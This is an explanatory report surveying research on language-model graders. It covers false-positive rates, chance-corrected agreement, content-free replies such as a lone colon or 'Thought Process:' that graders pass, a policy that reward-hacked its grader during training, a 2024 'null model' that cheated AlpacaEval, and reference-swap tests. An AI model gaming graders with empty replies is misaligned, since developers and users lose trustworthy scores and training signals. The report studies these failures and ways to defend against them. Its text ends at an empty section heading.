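# Do Language-Model Graders Track the Meaning of Free-Text Answers?

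## How a language model grades a free-text answer

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. It can also grade other models' answers. Given a prompt containing a question and an answer, it returns a verdict, which may be a pass or a fail, a score, or a preference between two answers. Researchers usually call a model in this role an "LLM judge" (LLM stands for large language model), but this report uses the plainer word "grader". Graders produce the scores on many benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions developers use to compare models. Developers also use graders' scores as rewards when training new models, and related models classify text as safe or harmful. All of these uses assume that the verdict depends on what the answer says.

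Free text needs a grader because simpler methods often mark it wrongly. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines grading as deciding whether a response belongs to the question's set of correct answers. A program can do this by comparing characters if the set contains only one string, but a question answered in ordinary prose almost always has more than one correct wording. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose stored answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation". An exact comparison would fail a model that wrote "the FBI" or "F.B.I.". A looser rule that accepts any answer containing "FBI" would wrongly pass "the CIA, not the FBI".

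Multiple choice avoids the difficulty by making one listed option the only correct answer, but it also changes the task from producing an answer to picking one. To see how much this matters, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to find the right option *without seeing the question*. It reached 83% on the second version of the benchmark TruthfulQA, where guessing gets 50%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gets 10%.

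People can grade prose, but they do it slowly. The human graders in the same study needed about a minute for each MMLU-Pro answer. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) ran 53,100 attempts at everyday computer tasks by AI agents (models that act through tools). At a minute each, one person would need 885 hours to grade them all.

### Four forms of grading

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, write a grader as a function that takes an item and a criterion to a verdict. For free text it pays to split the item in two:

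verdict = J(question, standard, answer)

The standard is whatever the prompt gives the model to judge an answer against. The common forms of grading differ mainly in which standard they use.

The grader's prompt can include a reference answer, which the grader treats as correct. The grader then only has to decide whether the response and the reference mean the same thing in the context of the question, which it can do without knowing how to solve the problem. In the prompt that Chandak and colleagues used, a matching response must contain at least as much information as the reference. It may be more specific ("Labrador" for "dog") or use other words, and a number must be within 1% of the reference. The prompt instructs the grader to assess only whether the response matches the reference, not whether it is correct.

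Other prompts set different standards for a correct answer. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) gave their grader a correct and an incorrect reference and told it to pass an answer if any part of it agreed with the correct one. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026), which tests what models know about English and Kiswahili for early reading lessons, uses a stricter prompt. Its grader must ignore differences in capitals, hyphens and spacing but reject any synonym missing from the list of accepted answers. The same reply can pass under one of these prompts and fail under another without any grader making a mistake.

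Graders often judge answers with many parts against a rubric, a written list of criteria. In ShellBench, 90 of the 100 tasks have a rubric, with 5 to 13 true-or-false criteria per task. The grader is itself an agent that opens the files the tested agent created or changed and rules on one criterion per turn, without seeing a reference answer. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. One task was to choose a restaurant for a dinner party from conflicting records. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed; 331 failed solely because they did not name the required source files. The grader may have applied the rubric perfectly in these cases, so whether the result is fair depends on the rubric.

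The prompt can also omit the reference answer and ask only whether the response is right. The grader then has to know the solution or work it out. On hard mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues compared grading with and without a reference on an agreement scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The large model DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.72 without a reference and 0.98 with one, and a model of only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with one. When two leading models of the time graded without a reference on the benchmarks with natural-language answers, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers marked correct. Stronger models know more answers, so the gap between grading with and without a reference has probably narrowed since. But a grader that could not have answered the question still has little to compare the response with. For some tasks, grading without a reference can be easier.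 If the task is to draw a network with a certain property, checking for the property can be easy, while deciding whether the network has the same structure as a reference network can be very hard.

Finally, the grader may see two answers to the same question and choose the better one, with or without a reference or rubric. This suits open-ended conversation, where nobody can write the correct reply in advance. The judgment is only relative, so the grader can still choose one answer when both are wrong.

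### When a verdict tracks meaning

An edit is *meaning-preserving* if it changes an answer's wording, length or layout but not what the answer claims, and *meaning-changing* if it makes a correct answer wrong or a wrong answer correct. A verdict tracks meaning if it stays the same under meaning-preserving edits and changes under meaning-changing ones. Chen and colleagues define a valid grader essentially this way. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of software tests for graders, generates both kinds of edit: paraphrases and spacing changes, which should not affect the verdict, and rewrites that violate the rubric but keep the topic and overall structure, which should reverse it.

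Chen and colleagues report two numbers for each grader: S, the share of meaning-preserving edits after which the verdict stays the same, and R, the share of meaning-changing edits after which it changes. Neither number is enough alone. A grader that passes every answer has S = 1 and R = 0, because its verdict stays the same even when an edit introduces an error. A grader that reverses its verdict after any edit, including a harmless change of punctuation, has S = 0 and R = 1. Averaging the two numbers doesn't solve the problem, since both of these useless graders would score 0.5. Chen and colleagues also prove that every combination of S and R is possible, so a grader with S = 1 can have any value of R.

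Chen and colleagues tested seven graders on judging whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, as when a finding about one river basin becomes a finding about all basins. On average S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, so the graders kept the same verdict for about two thirds of the edits that people recognised as overclaiming. Anyone who had tested only for stability would have thought these graders excellent. The figure of 0.319 should not be carried over to other kinds of question, because overclaiming is a subtle fault and checking a capital city against a reference is easier.

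Whether an edit changes the correct verdict depends on the grading standard. Swapping a word for its synonym preserves the correct verdict under the matching prompt of Chandak and colleagues, but can change it under the strict prompt of Lelièvre and colleagues. The size of the edit doesn't determine the answer, since a two-word change can reverse a claim that would survive rewriting the whole paragraph. Someone therefore has to judge the edits, and if a language model does, the experiment tests models against a model's judgment. Chen and colleagues had three people label all 478 edited pairs and dropped any type of edit on which agreement fell below 75%. Two supposedly harmless types, padding and elaboration, fell below that threshold, partly because phrases like "as is well known" look like filler but still assert something.

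A grader can satisfy this definition and still be wrong every time. If it always returned the opposite of the correct pass-or-fail verdict, its verdict would stay the same under a paraphrase and flip under a meaning-changing edit, as both halves of the definition require. Tracking meaning is necessary for a good grader, but one also has to measure whether its verdicts are correct.

### Two error rates and the pass rate

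A grader that passes or fails answers can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a wrong answer that it passes, and a false negative is a correct answer that it fails. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a grader by the two matching success rates:

- q1, the true-positive rate, is the share of correct answers that the grader passes.
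- q0, the true-negative rate, is the share of wrong answers that the grader fails.

"Correct" here means correct in the judgement of people. Let θ (theta) be the true share of correct answers among those that the tested model gave. This is the number a benchmark is after. What the benchmark observes is the share of answers that the grader passed, and those passes come from two places. Correct answers make up a share θ of the total, and the grader passes q1 of them. Wrong answers make up 1 − θ, and the grader lets through 1 − q0 of them. Adding the two gives

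observed pass rate = q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ)

Take a grader with q1 = 0.95 and q0 = 0.80, and a model that answers 60% of questions correctly. The pass rate is 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.57 + 0.08 = 0.65. With 1,000 answers the expected counts look like this:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 570 | 30 (false negatives) | 600 |
| Wrong answers | 80 (false positives) | 320 | 400 |
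| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

The model's score is five points too high. The direction of the error depends on the model as well as on the grader. A weak model gives many wrong answers, which creates many chances for false positives, while the grading errors for a strong model are mostly false negatives. Lee and colleagues show that the two kinds of error cancel where θ = (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1), which is 0.80 for this grader. The score is too high when θ is below that value and too low when θ is above it. At θ = 0.95, for example, the pass rate is about 0.91. If a grader passes everything (q1 = 1, q0 = 0), the pass rate is 1 whatever the model does. Anyone who knows q1 and q0 can correct the score by solving the identity for θ.

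Both rates are averages over a particular set of answers. A q0 of 0.80 may mean that the grader misses one wrong answer in five at random, or that it catches every blatant error and passes most of the subtle ones. In the second case, the same grader would have a lower q0 on answers from a model that makes subtler errors.

### Why agreement with people does not settle the question

Researchers usually validate a grader by having people mark a sample of the same answers and reporting how often the grader agrees with them. This figure alone can mean very little. If people mark 85% of the answers correct, a grader that passes every answer regardless of its content will agree with them 85% of the time.

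Cohen's kappa (κ) is the standard repair. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two markers would reach by chance if each kept their own pass rate and handed out verdicts independently of the other:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the probability that both would pass an answer by chance plus the probability that both would fail it by chance. For the grader that passes everything, it is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85. Observed agreement is also 0.85, so κ = 0. A κ of 1 would mean perfect agreement. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write programs that search source code for faults, compared its grader with a human majority on 600 verdicts. The two agreed on 92.67% of them. Each gave a positive verdict to a little over 55% of the items, so chance agreement was 50.60% and κ = (0.9267 − 0.5060) / (1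 − 0.5060) = 0.852.

The correction for chance agreement is often large. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 graders on MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended chat questions, and found that raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than κ for every grader. The best grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement of 84.9% and a κ of 0.511.

Kappa also has a problem, because it changes with the mix of correct and incorrect answers even when the grader stays the same. The grader from the worked example (q1 = 0.95, q0 = 0.80) agrees with people on 89% of answers when 60% are correct, and κ is 0.77. When it grades a stronger model, with 95% correct answers, agreement rises to 94% but κ falls to 0.55. The same effect appears among people. In *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), at least two of three annotators gave the same score to 99% of the items, yet their mean κ was only 0.24, largely because most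 items got the top score. Chandak and colleagues prefer the related Scott's π, which computes chance agreement from the average of the two pass rates, because at a fixed level of agreement κ is higher for a grader whose pass rate differs from the human one. In the 85% example, π for the grader that passes everything is slightly below zero. This is an improvement, but π still depends on the mix of answers.

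ShellBench is a current and fairly careful example of validation by agreement. Koc and colleagues had people grade a sample of its criteria without seeing the verdicts of its grader, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The two sides agreed on 89.9% of the criteria, with κ = 0.75. The paper also reports the two kinds of error separately, which is more useful than either number. The grader passed 12 of the 76 criteria that people failed, and failed 16 of the 202 that people passed, so q0 = 0.84 and q1 = 0.92 in the sample. Koc and colleagues stratified the sample by the grader's verdict, so the rates over the whole benchmark may differ. They also caution that the comparison does not establish accuracy on whole tasks. For example, a flawless attempt at a task with eight criteria passes only if the grader gets all eight right, which happens about half the time if it gets each right with probability 0.92 and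 its errors are independent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that every evaluation with a grader report its estimates of q0 and q1, and the ShellBench figures support that recommendation.

Some benchmarks check graders against each other instead. Lelièvre and colleagues take the majority verdict of three graders from three companies, and report that pairs of them agree on 93% to 99% of short answers. This method catches one grader's mistakes, but not an error that all three share. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that graders of agents' tool use agreed with each other more often without a reference (92.6%) than with one (79.1%), and κ was also higher without one (0.559 versus 0.419). The paper attributes the extra agreement to the prompt, which narrowed the range of verdicts, rather than to real consensus.

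High agreement with people, even when properly corrected for chance, does not show how a grader reached its verdicts. In most samples, correct answers differ from wrong ones in other ways too, and may be longer or better organised. Chen and colleagues tested predictors that used only such surface features on five public sets of labels. The predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A grader that relied on these features could agree with people on many answers and still miss a two-word edit that makes a right answer wrong. Testing for this requires pairs of answers that are nearly the same on the surface but make different claims. Matched test sets contain such pairs, but random samples hardly ever do.

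## Answers without content that graders accept

The simplest way to test whether a verdict depends on an answer's content is to grade an answer that has none, such as a single colon. A working grader should fail this answer whatever the question, so every pass is a false positive and nobody has to label the answers. The share of passes is 1 − q0 for this one kind of wrong answer.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came to this test by accident while training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference, and answers that passed earned the reward. During training, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). When Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions, it replied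 with only "Thought Process:" to 94.26% of them and only "Let's solve this problem step by step." to another 3%. The grader passed about 90% of these replies. The model had learned to earn the reward without answering the questions, which is a case of reward hacking.

### Ten replies and the graders that passed them

To find out how common the fault was, Zhao and colleagues chose ten replies with no answer in them: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They used each reply as the whole answer to every question in five sets. The sets were Multi-subject RLVR (6,000 factual and commonsense questions), a sample from NaturalReasoning (5,000 open-domain questions), GSM8K (1,319 school arithmetic problems), MATH (5,000 high-school maths problems) and AIME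 (933 maths competition problems).

The prompt for the general-purpose graders contained the question, the reply and the reference answer. The graders had to compare only the final answers, and return NO if the solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. A reply of only a colon has no final answer to compare, so even a lenient reading of these instructions cannot justify a pass.

The table gives the percentage of these replies that seven general-purpose graders passed.

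| Grader | Multi-subject RLVR, average of ten replies | Multi-subject RLVR, most successful reply | MATH, average of ten replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2 | 79.7 | 87.7 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 55.0 | 73.8 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 70.5 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 28.9 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.7 | 22.1 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.1 | 25.6 |

Some graders accepted most empty answers, and others accepted almost none. On the same questions, with the same prompt and the same ten replies, LLaMA3-70B accepted about 95 times as many as Claude 4 Sonnet.

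A grader that rarely accepts answers without content on one dataset can accept them often on another. Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest acceptance rate of the seven graders on Multi-subject RLVR, but on AIME it averaged 28.2% and accepted a single blank space 56.2% of the time. OpenAI's o1 accepted 0.4% of the replies on AIME but 17.6% on the much easier GSM8K.

The exact characters also matter, and their effect is hard to predict. General-Verifier, a model trained specifically to compare answers with references, accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of the AIME problems but a full stop on none. When Zhao and colleagues looked for new replies similar to their first ten, GPT-4o accepted "Solution:" on 36.6% of the GSM8K problems and "The solution" on 7.6%.

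The usual validation against people would have missed these failures. On 500 real answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with the majority of five human markers at κ = 0.88, and LLaMA3-70B at κ = 0.81. Ordinary samples include few answers without content, so a q0 measured on them mostly reflects wrong answers that do have content. The high agreement also limits what one can conclude from the test, because a grader that ignored answers altogether could not reach κ = 0.88. These graders evidently use the content of an answer when it has some, and the failures occur when it has none.

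### What raises and lowers the rate

Larger graders did not reliably pass fewer empty replies. Zhao and colleagues compared seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest passed the fewest empty replies, but it also graded real answers poorly, agreeing with people at only κ = 0.10. The share of empty replies passed rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

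They also tried two changes to the procedure. In the first, the grader wrote out its reasoning before the verdict (a "chain of thought"), and the majority of five such attempts decided. In the second, they left the question out of the prompt, so that the grader saw only the reply and the reference. For Qwen2.5-72B the average percentages passed were:

| Dataset | Standard prompt | Reasoning and majority of five | Question left out |
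|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 34.5 | 50.1 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 81.0 | 2.8 |
| AIME | 54.0 | 38.1 | 0.0 |

Reasoning and voting nearly solved the problem on one dataset and made it slightly worse on two others. Among other graders, Qwen2.5-7B got worse on all five datasets, and the rate at which it accepted answers without content on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%, while LLaMA3-8B improved on all five. Since the experiment introduced reasoning and voting together, we can't tell which one made the results worse. Voting alone is unlikely to help much when a grader makes the same mistake on nearly every attempt.

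Withholding the question from the grader worked far better, at least in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues recommend doing so for mathematics but advise caution in other subjects, because a grader often needs the question to decide whether two phrases give the same answer. For example, "the second one" may match a reference answer of "Paris" for one question but not for another. On NaturalReasoning, withholding the question would have helped little anyway.

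Removing the question may help because it leaves the grader with no problem to solve. Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude 4 sometimes ignored the instruction to compare the reply with the reference, and instead solved the problem itself and compared the reference with its own solution. A grader that does this will pass any reply if its own solution is correct. The researchers hypothesize that large graders tend to do this, while the smallest model looks for literal differences and the next sizes up accept loose similarities. The fall to zero on GSM8K and AIME without the question fits this explanation. So does the jump in Qwen2.5-7B's rate on GSM8K, since writing out its reasoning can help a small model solve a school arithmetic problem.

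But solving the problem cannot fully explain why graders accept empty replies. Qwen2.5-72B still passed half of the empty replies on NaturalReasoning without the question. On AIME, with the question, it passed "Solution" 90.9% of the time and a blank space 17.9% of the time. If it were only comparing the reference with its own solution, the choice of reply should hardly matter. LLaMA3-70B also passed more empty replies on AIME than on GSM8K, although the AIME problems are much harder to solve.

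A grader may also take the missing content from the reference answer, without solving the problem itself. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, gave Qwen2.5-72B constant replies to school science questions and read the cases that it wrongly credited. In some of them, the reply was just "solution", and the grader had reconstructed a correct justification from the reference answer and credited the student with it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) raises the similar possibility that graders that see images may infer the answer from the picture and supply it when the response has none. When the researchers removed a deterministic check from the scoring, their own grader passed 15.1% of 250 responses that had no final answer. These explanations are plausible, but none of the experiments isolates the cause.

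### Training a grader to reject empty answers

To fix this problem, Zhao and colleagues trained graders on many examples of answers that start a solution but never reach a result. They began with 160,000 existing training examples, each containing a question, a reference answer, a model's answer and a verdict from Qwen2.5-72B. They then drew 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, kept only the first sentence and labelled it a failure. A typical sentence lists what the problem asks for, such as a mode, a median and an average, without giving any of the values. None of the ten test replies appeared in the added examples. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on all 180,000 examples and called the two resulting graders Master-RM.

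Both Master-RM models rejected nearly all the empty replies. Across the five datasets, the 7-billion version passed 0.1% of them on average, and its highest rate for any reply on any dataset was 2.9%. The larger version passed 0.8% on average, with a high of 5.4%. On the 500 human-marked answers, the smaller model reached κ = 0.90, the same as GPT-4o, which suggests that training on extra failures did not make it fail good answers.

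The added sentences explain less of the drop than this account suggests. In an earlier project, some of the same researchers trained a 7-billion grader, Multi-sub RM, on the original 160,000 examples. It accepted an average of 1.1% of empty replies, against 12.6% for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. So most of the drop came before anyone added a truncated solution, though Multi-sub RM also used a different prompt, which may account for part of it. The additions mainly removed the remaining weak spots, such as a rate of 10.9% for "Thought process:" on NaturalReasoning. These resistant graders learned from verdicts supplied by Qwen2.5-72B, even though that model accepts most empty replies itself. Its verdicts on real answers were apparently good enough for the graders to learn the comparison without also learning to accept empty replies.

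The repair works to some extent beyond openers. The added sentences were English openers, but the trained graders also rejected punctuation, blanks and foreign words. Zhao and colleagues did not test phrases from the end of a solution, where a model typically claims to have checked its work, and they leave this to others.

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, ran a harder test by searching automatically for other short replies that graders accept and trying a large pool of them. They tested six general-purpose graders on four datasets. In 22 of the 24 combinations of grader and dataset, for more than 90% of the questions, the grader accepted at least one reply from the pool. For Master-RM, the figure was between 2% and 10%. This measure overstates how often any single reply works, because a question counts if any reply in the pool succeeds. But the search had targeted other models,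 and one aimed at Master-RM might find more replies that it accepts. When Li and colleagues attached the same replies to a wrong solution, Master-RM accepted none of the results.

All of these tests used fixed replies, but the original fault appeared during training, when the model could keep trying until something worked. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of errors in training rewards, point out that Zhao and colleagues never trained a model against Master-RM. Li and colleagues did train models against a different grader, Qwen3-30B. With the ordinary version, 5 of 10 training runs on MATH and 3 of 10 on GSM8K collapsed into outputs that the grader wrongly passed. When they used a version trained to reject the strings from their search, no run collapsed on either dataset. But according to Gupta and Joshi, a new search found replies that still passed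 the retrained graders between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

### The null model of 2024

An earlier result is often cited alongside these, although it concerns a different weakness. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the user asks, on three benchmarks of open-ended conversation. In one of them, AlpacaEval 2.0, a grader (GPT-4-1106-Preview) picks the better of two replies to each of 805 instructions, without a reference answer. The benchmark reports the tested model's win rate and a length-controlled version that adjusts for the grader's bias toward long replies.

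The null model's one irrelevant reply had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. Without the length adjustment, the null model won 76.9% of the comparisons. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference between its two rates to the reply being short, which the adjustment rewards. The same approach scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, where the best verified model had 82.6, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

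Zheng and colleagues engineered this reply to exploit the grading prompt, whereas the replies Zhao and colleagues studied were ordinary phrases that a model might produce unprompted. Simpler constant replies, which contained only self-praise or an instruction to choose them, won less than 1% of the comparisons. The null model shows that someone who set out to cheat a benchmark could have done so in 2024, but the failure of the simpler replies suggests that honest but empty answers would not have scored well on AlpacaEval. Part of the reason may be that an empty reply in a pairwise comparison has to beat a real one.

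### Newer graders

Most of the graders in these experiments are now old, but Li and colleagues tried the original ten replies on some newer open models and found the same weakness. At least one of the ten succeeded on 82.9% of MATH questions with Qwen3-30B, 68.0% with Llama-3.3-70B and 60.7% with Gemma-3-4B. These numbers are not comparable with the averages of Zhao and colleagues, because a question counts if any of the ten replies succeeds. For Qwen2.5-7B, which both teams tested on MATH, this way of counting gives 55.1%, against an average of 22.1% per reply.

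In an experiment on science questions by Deng and colleagues, by contrast, Qwen2.5-72B rejected more than 90% of constant replies, which ranged from "Solution" and "I don't know" to texts designed to manipulate the grader. The prompt included a rubric as well as the reference. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the same model had passed between 51% and 88% of empty replies, depending on the dataset. The two studies differ in their questions, prompts and grading scales, so it is unclear whether the rubric helped. The pass rate depends on the rest of the grading set-up as well as the model.

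The evidence for more recent commercial models is indirect. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 responses for required elements. It credited an absent element 10.4% of the time and missed a present one 0.1% of the time. The grader was again too lenient, but in most cases a wrong statement on the same topic replaced the missing element, and the 10.4% rate doesn't separate these cases from empty ones.

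Nobody appears to have published a re-test of either the ten replies or the null model on the leading graders of 2026. The benchmarks are still in use. *JudgeArena* (2026) ran AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench with a newer grader, Gemma-4-31B-IT. The low rates of o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet on Multi-subject RLVR give some reason to expect that today's best graders reject most empty answers, but this still needs to be tested because Claude 4 Sonnet's rate on AIME was 28.2%.

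## Whether the grader follows the reference or rubric it is given

One can test whether a grader follows its reference or rubric by changing it while keeping the answer the same. If the reference answer is Paris in one run and Lyon in the next, the reply "Paris" should pass the first time and fail the second. A grader that returns the same verdict both times is not using the reference.

### When the reference is correct

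Graders do well when they have a correct reference. In the mathematics experiment by Chandak and colleagues, a rule-based program that checks whether two mathematical expressions are equal supplied the true verdicts on answers from Qwen2.5-7B. Given the reference, even a grader with 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with the program. Multiple choice agreed with it far less, with a π of 0.26, and 85% of its errors were false positives.

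One variant of multiple choice shows the model each option separately and gives credit only if it accepts the right one and rejects all the others. This variant put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from matching, but its π was only 0.43 because it often gave credit for the wrong questions.

People marked 800 responses from four leading models on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), where the answers are in prose. Chandak and colleagues kept the questions that both annotators considered specific enough to have a single correct answer, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. On these questions, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4-Scout, when given a reference answer, agreed with a human marker about as well as a second human did. Graders without a reference agreed less, and multiple-choice scoring agreed even less.

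The choice of method also changed which models looked best. Among the 17 models compared, GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose in the rankings when they had to write their answers. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. Scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20%, to 60% for the best models. Using a different model to match answers hardly changed the rankings.

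These results cover only questions with one correct answer, and the filter for such questions removed more than half of the original set. Chandak and colleagues also did not test replies written to get past the grader, such as vague ones or ones that list several answers. More importantly, their references were correct, so a large model that knows the answer can reach the right verdict without reading the reference. The 1.7-billion-parameter grader probably did use the reference, since a model of that size could not have solved many of the problems itself. Testing whether a strong grader follows the reference or relies on its own knowledge requires giving it wrong references.

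### Swapping the reference

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, ran this test on thirteen graders. They took about 3,450 questions from four sets: NQ-Open, PopQA, SciQ (science exam questions) and FreshQA. Each question had its original reference and a false one. In a *random swap*, the false reference was another answer from the same set with the same type label, such as person or date. In a *plausible swap*, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer. The researchers dropped any plausible reference that at least one grader marked correct.

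GPT-4o then wrote a full-sentence answer to go with each reference. For the question of who is Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, one answer names Shere Khan and the other names Bing Russell, an actor. Two references and two answers make four pairings, and the correct verdict for each follows from the design:

- original reference, original answer: pass
- original reference, swapped answer: fail
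- swapped reference, swapped answer: pass
- swapped reference, original answer: fail

A grader's accuracy under each reference is its average over the two answers. With original references, most graders scored well above 90%. With swapped references, many scored far lower, and random swaps on SciQ lowered accuracy the most. The table gives percentages for six of the thirteen graders on those questions. "Think" marks versions trained to reason at length before they reply.

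| Grader | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Swapped answers passed under the swapped reference | Original answers failed under the swapped reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 85.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 47.1 | 23.1 |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 24.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.0 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 74.6 |
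| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 91.8 |

The last two columns should average to the swapped accuracy, and they do except for a small discrepancy in the row for Qwen-3-30B-think.

GPT-4o's accuracy was near 50% because it rejected almost every answer, not because it was guessing. It rejected answers like "Bing Russell", which matched the reference, and true answers, which did not. In effect, an answer had to both match the reference and be true to pass. Qwen-3-4B-think passed most answers that met either condition. A grader that ignored the reference and judged only by the facts would have scored 0%, because when the reference is false, every correct verdict contradicts the facts. None of the graders scored close to 0%, so all of them used the reference to some extent.

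Plausible swaps lowered accuracy less than absurd ones. With plausible swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell to 77.1% and Qwen-3-30B's to 72.6%. Lee and colleagues suggest that an absurd reference conflicts more sharply with what the model has learned. They also found smaller drops on PopQA, where most questions ask "who" and one name can replace another without making nonsense.

### Evidence that the grader's own knowledge interferes

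Lee and colleagues attribute the errors to parametric knowledge, meaning what a model retains from its training rather than from its prompt. They first took questions that the grader itself answered differently from the original reference, and used the grader's answer as the swapped reference. The drop in accuracy nearly disappeared on NQ-Open, so replacing a reference does not in itself cause the errors.

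This result is less decisive than it looks. On these questions, the *original* reference conflicts with the grader's own answer. If conflict alone made grading worse, accuracy should be lower with the original than with the swap, but the two accuracies were almost equal. Graders may follow a reference they would not have given themselves as long as it is believable. Some of the conflicts were also very mild. For example, GPT-4o answered "secularism" where the reference had "separationism".

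Two other comparisons fit the theory better. Every grader's accuracy dropped more when the false reference was one of the 50 people among PopQA's answers with the most Wikipedia views than when it was one of the 50 with the fewest. A model has learned enough about Elizabeth II to rule her out as a goalkeeper, but may have learned almost nothing about an obscure person. On FreshQA, accuracy dropped less for facts that change quickly, which models are less certain about after training.

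Changing the prompt helped only partly. For GPT-4o on SciQ with random swaps, the gap between original and swapped accuracy was 48.7 points with the standard prompt. An explicit instruction to judge only by the reference reduced it to 34.1 points, worked examples left it nearly unchanged at 49.2, and asking for written reasoning first raised it to 66.2. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the model had used facts about the world to override the reference. Because these cases were chosen for their wrong verdicts, they show how such errors arise but not how often. However, written reasoning narrowed the gap for plausible swaps on all four sets.

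### Whether more capable graders still do this

Lee and colleagues conclude that increasing a model's capacity does not fix the fault, and they call it a fundamental limitation. Their results support the first claim for ordinary models. Qwen-2.5-32B had a larger gap than Qwen-2.5-7B on NQ-Open, and Qwen-3-30B had a larger gap than Qwen-3-4B.

The paper's own results for GPT-5 do not support the wider conclusion. GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points on any of the four sets, with either kind of swap. Training to reason also greatly reduced the drop at a fixed model size. On SciQ, accuracy fell by 49.3 points for Qwen-3-30B and by 13.8 for its reasoning version. The smaller reasoning version, with 4 billion parameters, fell by 40.0. The fault was evidently common among the graders of 2024 and early 2025, but at least one strong model showed very little of it by August 2025. Oddly,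 asking GPT-4o to reason made the fault worse, while training Qwen to reason reduced it, and the paper does not explain the difference.

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) gives a reason for caution about newer models. Six models were given passages that agreed with or contradicted what each model already held to be true, and were told to answer only from the passage. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible contradictory passages than with agreeing ones, the largest gap of the six. When told to ignore the passage and answer from memory, GPT-5.2 was still influenced by the passage, and its accuracy fell from 89.2% with an agreeing passage to 33.7% with a plausible contradictory one.

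But GPT-5.2 was answering multiple-choice questions in these experiments, not grading. The only grader that Sun and colleagues tested was GPT-4o. On 50 examples, its agreement with people was κ = 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the people. In one example, the question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference was "Yes". The answer repeated a doctored passage that recommended home treatment with sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous, although the reference required only a yes. Sun and colleagues suggest that stronger models may amplify this bias in grading, but they are extrapolating from how GPT-5.2 answered questions, and the direct test of GPT-5 as a grader suggests the opposite. Comparing two short answers may be easier for a model than setting aside its knowledge while reading a whole passage.

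### Reversing the rubric

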